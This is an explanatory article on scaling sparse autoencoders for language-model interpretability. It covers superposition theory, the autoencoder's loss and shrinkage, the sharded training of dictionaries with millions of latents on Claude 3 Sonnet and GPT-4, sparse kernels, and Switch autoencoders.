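# Scaling sparse autoencoders to frontier language models: size, reconstruction error, and dead and dense latents

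## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why might a large model need millions of latents?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the long vector of numbers found at one point in the larger model's computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a city, a tone of voice or a kind of programming error. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, argued for the method using small models.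 Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million directions. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to GPT-4 with 16 million.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation. In some layers, each number in this vector is the output of one neuron. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean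 text. Inception v1, an older image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out the theory behind sparse autoencoders in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They define a feature as a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model stores more features than the space has dimensions.

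A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. Features whose directions are not exactly perpendicular interfere with each other. For example, if five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon and two neighbours are both present at strength 1, reading the first along its own direction gives 1.31, because the neighbour 72 degrees away adds 0.31. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

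Training does find such arrangements, at least in small networks. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

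*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to store two on-off features in a single number, by subtracting the second from the first. The result is positive when only the first is on and negative when only the second is on. The code fails only when both are on and cancel to zero, which happens once in ten thousand times if each is independently on one time in a hundred. The read-out has to treat positive and negative numbers differently, because a purely linear one never recovers more than half the variance of either feature.

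Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions stay perpendicular. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could activate at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They attribute this to the usual prediction loss, which can be lower when a neuron covers more than one feature. In a toy case with four mutually exclusive features and one neuron, the loss is about 0.7 if the neuron covers two features and about 0.8 if it covers only one.

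Most of the large autoencoders work on the residual stream, which has no neurons to read. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum that holds one vector per token. The sum starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own result. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but this is limited room for what the layers add. Halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have already fed into the stream for each of its dimensions. Its coordinates also have no special status, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that touch it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A researcher who wants the features of the subject model (the language model under study) therefore has to find their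 directions some other way.

### The architecture and its loss

Finding a set of directions from which every activation can be built sparsely is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder is a cheap approximate solution. Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. An encoder turns it into $n$ values, with $n$ larger than $d$, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

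$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each of the $n$ entries of $z$ is a latent. Its row in $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the direction along which it reads the activation, and its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it writes into the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ works as a threshold for each latent, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is a constant offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. All the latents together, with their writing directions, make up the dictionary. The word "latent" keeps the autoencoder's units apart from the subject model's features, which a latent may or may not capture. (Many papers use "feature" for both.)

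The original training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error, which pushes the reconstruction towards the activation. The second, the L1 penalty, penalizes the sum of all the latents' values with weight $\lambda$. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with $2d$ latents could copy any activation perfectly by giving each coordinate one latent for its positive part and one for its negative part, and nobody would learn anything from the result.

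The penalty depends on how large the latents' values are, but its purpose is to limit how many latents are active. An autoencoder could lower the penalty without using fewer latents by shrinking every latent's value and lengthening its writing direction to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by giving the writing directions unit length, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each value in the penalty by the length of its direction. Some later designs drop the penalty altogether. One of them, TopK, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero.

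Bricken and colleagues chose an autoencoder over stronger dictionary learning algorithms partly because it can be trained on billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the subject model itself cannot access. That worry applies less to an autoencoder whose encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, because such an encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the model.

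### A worked example

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of five latents and receives the three-dimensional activation $x = (2, -0.5, -1)$. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the biases are zero and that each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same unit vector.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with the activation | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
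| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two latents are active, so the decoder adds 2 × (1, 0, 0) and 1.1 × (0, −0.6, −0.8), which gives (2, −0.66, −0.88). This differs from the activation by (0, 0.16, −0.12), so the squared error is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04.

With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3.1 = 0.31 and the total loss is 0.35. Lowering latent 5 from 1.1 to 1.05 raises the squared error from 0.04 to 0.0425 but reduces the penalty to 0.305, so the loss drops to 0.3475. The penalty therefore makes active latents slightly weaker than they should be for the best reconstruction.

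Papers on sparse autoencoders share several measures, and the example gives values for the first few. Width, written *n*, is the total number of latents, here five. The active latents are those with a non-zero value on a given token, here two. Their number is written as *k* when the design fixes it and as L0 when it is an average over tokens. Normalised MSE is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. If the mean activation were zero, the example would score 0.04/5.25, or about 0.008. A dead latent is one that did not activate over a long sample of text, and any other latent is alive. Templeton and colleagues set the sample length at 10 million tokens, which Gao and colleagues adopted. A dense latent is one that activates on a large share of tokens, often defined as more than a tenth. Downstream loss is the subject model's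 loss in predicting text when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace its activations.

### Why so many latents

The equations don't determine the autoencoder's width. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that a model as broad as GPT-4 needs a great many sparse features to represent its state. The intuition is that such a model can answer questions about an enormous number of people, places, products and code idioms, each of which comes up very rarely.

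*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough census of what one large model can recall. It collects 100 million short factual statements from GPT-4.1 by asking about one subject, then about each name that appears in the answers, and so on. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) counts more than a million people in the collection and puts its average factual accuracy at 75%. An earlier run on the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 2.9 million entities, even with an artificial cap on its depth, according to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025).

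If each of those entities has its own direction, a dictionary of a hundred thousand latents will miss nearly all of them. But a model might represent a minor Danish footballer as a combination of "Danish", "footballer" and a few other features, and so represent a million people with far fewer than a million features. Bricken and colleagues faced the same question with the word "the", for which they found hundreds of latents, such as one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The L1 penalty may have produced some of these, because it penalizes one narrow latent less than two general ones. They still thought the narrow features were partly real, since a model that stores "the" and "physics" separately cannot predict the next word as precisely as one that stores the combination. By the same reasoning, the true number of features could far exceed any count of entities. OpenAI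 wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may take "billions or trillions of features".

Whether the residual stream has room for so many is a question that theory can partly answer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many dimensions a layer needs to hold *m* features, of which at most *k* are active at once, if one linear reading per feature must recover its value for every possible combination. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and that hardly fewer will do. Extra features are therefore cheap, because *m* enters only through its logarithm, while letting twice as many be active together costs about four times the dimensions. A decoder free to use any non-linear method needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*). Adding a bias and a ReLU to the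 linear reading, as a sparse autoencoder does, does not help much here. (It helped a good deal in the example of two features in one number, but there the reading only had to be right on average.)

Rare features can be hard to find even when an autoencoder has enough latents to represent them. In the widest autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, with 33,554,432 latents, Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300 active on an average token. If activations were spread evenly, each latent would be active less than once per 110,000 tokens, and a latent for an obscure town would be active far less often. Before the large runs, Bricken and colleagues had estimated that an autoencoder with a million latents for a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. Because the features are rare, they wrote, training it might require a substantial part of the subject model's own training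 text. They thought it plausible that the autoencoder could be more expensive than the model.

### What the method takes for granted

The argument for using millions of latents assumes that features are linear, sparse and countable. All three were working assumptions in 2024, and experiments have since tested them.

A sparse autoencoder relies on two assumptions about linearity. The first, built into the decoder, is that activations are sums of feature directions. The second, built into the encoder, is that a linear readout with a threshold can recover each feature's strength. The bounds of Garg and colleagues show that the second assumption is stronger than the first. Some features may also vary along a curve, in which case no single direction would capture them.

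A simple argument for sparsity is that any given sentence touches on only a few of the things one could talk about. Finding sparse latents doesn't confirm this, though, because the autoencoder's sparsity penalty makes the latents sparse whatever the data.

Countability is the most doubtful of the three, because there is no agreed definition of a feature. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues settled on "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and conceded that this is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed question. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different latents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a fixed list of features.

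In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are exactly linear and sparse, and the inputs are varied enough, the list of features is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features at a time, and a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. An autoencoder too narrow for the whole list should, under further conditions on its training data and sparsity, recover the most common features first. They tested this with widths from 512 to 131,072 and found that about 70% of the latents at a width of roughly 4,000 had a match in every wider dictionary, which is more stability than most researchers had expected. However, they tested only two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, and their widest dictionary had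 less than a hundredth as many latents as the one trained on GPT-4.

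## How were sparse autoencoders scaled to millions of latents?

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues later recalled a major concern that it might not scale feasibly and so would be of little practical use for AI safety. Part of the difficulty was the compute required, since an autoencoder with millions of latents can have more parameters than GPT-3. By June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained an autoencoder with millions of latents.

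### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic published first, on 21 May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. They chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the model's layers of neurons, so the autoencoder needs less compute. A feature that several layers build together can also appear there in one place. They picked the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there.

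Tuning a run with 34 million latents by trial and error would take too much compute, so Anthropic's team trained many smaller autoencoders with different numbers of latents and training steps, and fitted trends to the results. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest run and to narrow the range of learning rates to try. All three autoencoders averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token, and their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which corresponds to a normalised MSE of at most 0.35. The team posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026, two years after first publishing it, with the same figures.

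On 6 June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens. They had developed their methods on GPT-2 small and a series of smaller models built like GPT-4. They took the activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many features not yet specialized for predicting the next token. They gave the model text in stretches of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior. They also ran out of compute while the largest autoencoder's error was still falling.

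Anthropic's largest dictionary has twice as many latents as OpenAI's. But about 65% of its latents were dead by the end of training, compared with 7% of OpenAI's, which left Anthropic's with roughly 12 million working latents and OpenAI's with about 15 million.

### More layers instead of wider dictionaries

Outside researchers could make little use of either dictionary because the models they were trained on are proprietary, though OpenAI did release its code, a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a viewer for browsing the GPT-4 latents. Each dictionary also covered only one point in its model. Tracing how a model computes something requires a dictionary at every layer, because a researcher needs to know which features are present at one layer and which features the next layer produces from them.

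In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team released the weights of more than 400 autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting the versions of each with different numbers of active latents. The autoencoders cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and three layers of the one with 27 billion. At each layer of the two smaller models, the team trained autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks and on the residual stream, which those blocks write to. Most have between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. The widest have 1,048,576, the same as the narrowest of Anthropic's three, and the team trained those at only three layers in each of the smaller models.

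Other groups trained similar suites on other models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama Scope, which covers Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's sequel to Gemma Scope. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released autoencoders for every layer of seven of its models. For the mixture-of-experts models among them, which use only part of their parameters on each token, the team also trained dictionaries 64 times as wide as the residual stream. He and colleagues, some of whom also work at Alibaba, trained a separate suite on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 using only 14 GPUs.

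| Subject model | Date | Width | Active latents | Training tokens | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | May 2024 | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | under 300 on average | one pass over the data | examples of what activates the latents |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | June 2024 | 16 million | fixed by TopK | 40 billion | viewer for the latents; code; weights for GPT-2 small only |
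| Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B (Lieberum and colleagues) | August 2024 | 16,384 to 1.0 million | several settings for each location | 4 to 16 billion | weights |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (*Qwen-Scope*) | May 2026 | 32,768 to 131,072 | 50 or 100 | sample of in-house pretraining text | weights |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, instruction-tuned (He and colleagues) | June 2026 | about 16,000 and 65,000 for the 1.7B model | 80 or 160 for the 1.7B model | about 9 billion | weights and code promised |

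None of the later suites in the table has an autoencoder nearly as wide as the widest of 2024, but their total numbers of latents are similar to those widths. Across all layers and settings, *Qwen-Scope* has about 37 million latents in 544 autoencoders. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million in its main release, though Lieberum and colleagues think that many of these overlap. Anthropic put about as many into a single dictionary for one layer.

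OpenAI has since trained autoencoders on GPT-4o, and the interpretability company Goodfire has trained them on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Anthropic has moved towards cross-layer transcoders, which are related to autoencoders. Their latents are computed from the residual stream at one layer and used to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and later ones.

### Splitting one autoencoder across 512 processors

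The width of GPT-4's residual stream is unpublished. Suppose it is 12,288, the width of GPT-3's, and that "16 million" stands for 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, since the other widths in the OpenAI paper are powers of two. The encoder and the decoder each have one number for every pair of latent and dimension, so the autoencoder has

$$2nd = 2 \times 16{,}777{,}216 \times 12{,}288 \approx 412 \text{ billion parameters,}$$

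apart from a few biases. GPT-3 has 175 billion.

So many parameters do not fit on one processor. At four bytes each they take up 1.6 terabytes. The optimizer, Adam, stores two more numbers for every parameter, and Gao and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights, which brings the total to 6.6 terabytes before any gradients. A large GPU of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory. (They do not say how many bytes they used per number, so these totals are only a rough guide.)

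Their solution was to cut the dictionary into 512 shards. With the assumed width, each shard holds 32,768 latents, along with the reading and writing directions of those latents, or about 800 million parameters. A forward pass then goes as follows:

1. Every shard receives the same activation and computes its dot products with its own 32,768 reading directions. These values, before TopK sets most of them to zero, are the pre-activations.
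2. The shards exchange their largest pre-activations to find out which *k* latents are the largest in the whole dictionary.
3. Each shard multiplies the writing directions of its own winning latents by their values, and adds up the results.
4. The shards add their partial sums together, which gives the reconstruction.

TopK needs the exchange in step 2 because, unlike with a plain ReLU, whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own. The *k* largest pre-activations could all be on one shard, so guaranteeing an exact result would require every shard to send its *k* largest for every token, and most of these would be discarded. Gao and colleagues reduced this traffic by capping what each shard could send, at what they call a capacity factor of 2. In mixture-of-experts models, where the term comes from, this usually means twice an even share. With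 such a cap, a latent that belongs in the top *k* can occasionally be left out because its shard has more large pre-activations than it can send.

Some of the usual methods for training language models do not help with sparse autoencoders, because they rely on a model having many layers and an autoencoder has only two. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different processors, and fully sharded data parallelism gathers the weights of one layer at a time as they are needed. Having only two layers also leaves few chances to send data while the processors compute something else.

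The simplest alternative is data parallelism, in which every processor holds a complete copy of the autoencoder and works on its own share of the tokens. The processors then have to combine their gradients, one for each parameter, after every step. Lieberum and colleagues used this method for their narrowest dictionaries, for which loading the data took longer than the computation. They split the others by latents, as OpenAI did.

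With data parallelism, the chips must combine 2*nd* gradients at each step. With a split dictionary, they mainly combine the reconstructions, which have *d* numbers for each token in the batch. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents and a batch of 4,096 tokens, there are 64 times as many gradients as reconstruction numbers. With the split dictionary and DeepMind's settings, one batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so a full run of 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

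### Sparse kernels and the cost of a run

The other large saving comes from skipping multiplications by zero. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divide a training step into six large computations: the forward passes of the encoder and decoder, and the gradients for the encoder's weights, the decoder's weights, the latents' values and the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. As an ordinary matrix multiplication, each takes about 2*nd* operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for every pair of latent and dimension.

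Five of the six computations do not need that much work. The decoder only has to add up the writing directions of the *k* active latents. A latent that TopK has set to zero has no effect on the error for that token, so its weights get no gradient from that token and the program can leave it out of the gradient computations. For the offset's gradient, the program can add up the gradients over the whole batch and then multiply once, instead of multiplying separately for each token. Only the encoder's forward pass needs the full work, because the program has to compute all the latents to find the largest ones.

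Gao and colleagues wrote their own kernels, which are small programs that carry out a single operation on a GPU, to take advantage of this. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and the other multiplies two dense matrices but computes only the entries that the next step will use. For the assumed GPT-4 autoencoder, the cost per token with and without these kernels is

$$\text{all six dense: } 6 \times 2nd = 12nd \approx 2.5 \text{ trillion operations}$$

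$$\text{only the encoder's forward pass dense: } 2nd \approx 0.41 \text{ trillion operations}$$

The second line leaves out very few operations. With 128 active latents, for example, the four computations that now use only the active latents take about 3 million operations each. The gradient for the offset adds another 3 million per token when spread over a batch of 131,072 tokens. Together they come to about 0.004% of the encoder's forward pass, which is why the saving is so close to its theoretical limit of six times. A real program also spends time moving data and finding the *k* largest values, so operation counts don't translate directly into running time. Gao and colleagues found that in practice the encoder's forward pass took up much of the compute, and the pre-activations, of which a batch has 2.2 trillion, took up much of the memory. They report that a naive implementation can be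 ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

Over 40 billion tokens, the dense version would take about 1 × 10²³ operations and the sparse one about 1.6 × 10²². Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so on these assumptions OpenAI's autoencoder took about 5% as much compute as GPT-3, and would have taken about 30% without the sparse kernels. These figures exclude running GPT-4 to produce the activations. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for all of Gemma Scope at over 20% of GPT-3's.

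By that measure, a large AI company could easily train a dictionary of 16 million latents, but OpenAI thinks a full map might need billions. A dictionary with one billion latents on the same residual stream would have about 25 trillion parameters, and training it on 40 billion tokens would take roughly three times as much compute as training GPT-3, even with sparse kernels. The actual compute would be higher, because wider autoencoders also need more tokens to converge.

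### Batch size, learning rate and outliers

Earlier work mostly used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most of their experiments, because the processors have to coordinate at every step and larger batches mean fewer steps. Training on 40 billion tokens takes about 305,000 steps at this size, compared with nearly 10 million at 4,096. Large batches can make training less efficient, because the weights are updated less often for the same amount of data. In tests on GPT-2 small, different batch sizes converged to the same error once the other settings were right. However, batch size substantially affected the lowest error a run could reach on a limited compute budget.

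Large batches also cause a numerical problem. A rare latent may be active on only one or two of the 131,072 tokens in a batch, so its gradient becomes extremely small when averaged over the whole batch. Adam normally corrects for this by dividing each gradient by a running estimate of its size. But it also adds a small constant to the estimate to avoid dividing by zero, and if the gradient is smaller than the constant, the correction fails and the latent hardly learns. Gao and colleagues set the constant to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 10⁻⁸ in the Gemma and Qwen3 suites, and lowered it further for some of their largest runs.

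The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, must fall as the dictionary gets wider. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training still converged was proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million multiplies the width by 128, so the rate must fall by a factor of about 11. They tested different rates on small autoencoders and extrapolated to the large ones. Templeton and colleagues did something similar but fitted the best rate to the compute budget instead of the width. It is unclear how general the square-root rule is. Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate for every width from 16,384 to 1,048,576, whereas under the square-root rule it would have changed eightfold. However, they used a different activation function and much smaller batches than Gao and colleagues.

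On GPT-4, the higher learning rates made training unstable unless the team also clipped the gradients, scaling down any whose length exceeded a set limit. They had not needed to do this on GPT-2 small. Clipping affected the error that a run could reach with a given amount of compute, but not the error at convergence. The running average of the weights also helped slightly, by allowing somewhat higher learning rates.

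Some instability comes from the subject model. A few tokens, often the first in a text, produce activations far larger than the rest, and squared error gives these a huge weight. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of the ten models they studied, such outliers put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. To limit this problem, Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length, Lieberum and colleagues left out the special tokens marking the start and end of a text, and the Qwen Team discarded activations above a certain size. These choices also affect the reported scores. One of Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, so Anthropic's 65% on Claude 3 Sonnet is hard to compare with percentages from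 other models.

### Storing the activations

The activations used to train an autoencoder take up far more space than the text they come from, because each token produces thousands of numbers. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues stored each number in four bytes. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model filled about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), or nearly 14 kilobytes per token. All the activations for Gemma Scope came to about 20 pebibytes, 200 times as much. At the same precision, 40 billion tokens from one layer of GPT-4 would take up about 2 petabytes, assuming a width of 12,288.

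A developer can avoid storing activations by running the subject model again whenever an autoencoder needs data. DeepMind's team stored them because they calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually cost less than a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They also wanted to retrain autoencoders with different sparsity settings without running Gemma again. Generating activations on the fly makes more sense for a developer who knows all the settings in advance or lacks enough fast disks.

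The disks have to be fast because an autoencoder is so shallow that it processes data very quickly. In the example above, a batch of 4,096 activations is about 56 megabytes and takes 45 milliseconds, so the chips would need about 1.2 gigabytes per second. This agrees with the team's statement that one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model needs to read more than a gibibyte (about 1.1 gigabytes) per second. The team often trained several autoencoders on the same activations at once, so they set up servers that read each batch from disk and passed it to all of them. If one training run fell behind, the servers reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

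### Switch autoencoders

With sparse kernels, nearly all the remaining compute goes into comparing each activation with every latent in the dictionary. Most of these comparisons are wasted, because perhaps a hundred latents out of millions will be active. Gao and colleagues suggested avoiding them by adapting ideas from mixture-of-experts models. A few months later, Mudide and colleagues did this with the Switch autoencoder, which divides the latents into *N* groups, called experts, and uses only one group for each activation.

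A small extra network, the router, makes the choice. It gives each expert a probability based on the activation and picks the expert with the highest one. That expert, $E_{i^*}$, then works like an ordinary TopK autoencoder with *n*/*N* latents, and the output is

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

where $p_{i^*}(x)$ is the probability that the router gave to the chosen expert. Multiplying by the probability looks odd, but the router could not learn without it. Picking the highest of several numbers has no useful gradient, whereas the size of the winning probability affects the error directly, so training can adjust it.

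The router might still send nearly all activations to a few experts and leave the rest unused. To discourage this, the training loss has a second term, $N \sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of activations that go to expert *i* and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. With eight experts, this term is 1 when they share the activations equally and 8 when the router sends every activation to one expert with probability 1.

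The computation per token falls by a factor of *N*, because the router adds almost none. Dividing the assumed GPT-4 autoencoder into 128 experts would give each expert 131,072 latents and reduce the encoder's forward pass from 412 billion operations per token to 3.2 billion, though all 412 billion parameters would still need to be stored. If each expert sat on its own processor, the shards would also no longer need to exchange candidates, because the *k* selected latents would all come from the same expert.

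Mudide and colleagues tested Switch autoencoders mainly on GPT-2 small, with about 820 million tokens. At equal compute, Switch autoencoders did better than ordinary ones. For example, eight experts with 24,576 latents each had a lower error than one TopK autoencoder with 24,576 latents, using about the same compute per token. Switch autoencoders could also often match an ordinary autoencoder's error with about a tenth of the training compute. At equal width, they did worse than TopK autoencoders. The gap was small on the residual stream, where they explained 95.5% of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 96.1% for TopK, but it was larger on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

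The likely reason for the loss is duplication. Suppose the router sends recipes to one expert and court rulings to another. Some recipes and some rulings are in French, so both experts need a latent for French, and one of the two is redundant. Any division of the features will cause some duplication, because features from different groups sometimes occur together. Mudide and colleagues found no pairs of latents with almost the same writing direction in the TopK autoencoders, but between 5% and 10% of latents in the Switch autoencoders belonged to such a pair. The gap in error at equal width shrank as the autoencoders grew, and the team expects it to matter little at the sizes where the savings would be most useful.

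In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) later trained a Switch autoencoder with 32 experts and 24,576 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and found that it did not outperform a TopK autoencoder with only 768 latents. Mudide and colleagues, who had also used 32 experts with 768 latents each, had reported an error only slightly worse than that of a TopK autoencoder with all 24,576. Differences in the training settings may explain the disagreement, since Xu and colleagues describe training with a single active expert as unstable.

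Their remedy is to have the router pick two or more experts and keep the *k* largest latents across all of them. In the example, a French recipe could then use one expert for cooking and another for French. They also changed the encoder to push the reading directions within each expert further apart. With both changes, they report 24% lower reconstruction error than earlier mixture-of-experts autoencoders, with almost none of the duplication. Most of the improvement came from going from one active expert to two, and further experts added little.

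All of this evidence comes from small models. The widest Switch autoencoders in the comparisons at equal compute had 196,608 latents, about a hundredth as many as the autoencoder for GPT-4. The two suites that Alibaba researchers published in 2026 use ordinary, undivided autoencoders.

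## What is lost in reconstruction when fewer latents may be active?

After choosing a dictionary's width, a developer still has to decide how many latents may be active on each token. Fewer active latents give a person less to read, and Gao and colleagues found that simple token patterns are then better predictors of when a latent activates, but the reconstruction is worse. In the five-latent example of the first section, where the activation was (2, −0.5, −1), the squared error is 5.25 with no active latents, 1.25 with only the strongest active, and 0.04 with two.

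### The frontier between sparsity and error

To measure this trade-off, researchers train several autoencoders of the same width with different numbers of active latents (L0) and plot each one's error against its L0. The points form a falling curve called the reconstruction-sparsity frontier. One method beats another if its curve is lower, meaning it has less error at the same L0. The curves also show how many active latents each method needs to reach the same error. If two curves cross, the better method depends on the L0 a developer wants.

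A fair comparison should account for differences in sparsity and training compute. With an L1 penalty, a developer cannot set L0 directly and has to try different weights λ, so Gao and colleagues interpolated between runs to estimate each method's error at exactly 128 active latents. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, criticized an earlier comparison that used the run nearest to the target L0, which left the methods noticeably different in sparsity. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design that takes up to 50% more compute per training step, so they compared it with ordinary autoencoders that had 50% more latents.

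### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty do badly on this chart partly because the penalty makes active latents too weak, as in the first section's example. To see by how much, suppose a single latent could reconstruct an activation perfectly with a value of $a$. At a value of $z$ its loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give, the latent takes the value 1/2. The penalty does its job when it sets weak latents to zero. But it also takes $\lambda/2$ off every latent that stays active, which adds error without making anything sparser. Researchers call this shrinkage.

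Raising λ to get fewer active latents makes shrinkage worse. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with about 22 active latents, the penalty reduced their values by roughly 25%.

The ReLU causes a similar problem. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. Suppose the pre-activation is about 1 in the first case and up to 0.3 in the second. A plain ReLU would then activate the latent on many tokens where the feature is absent. Lowering the latent's bias by 0.3 removes these false positives, but it also lowers the activation from about 1 to about 0.7 when the feature is present.

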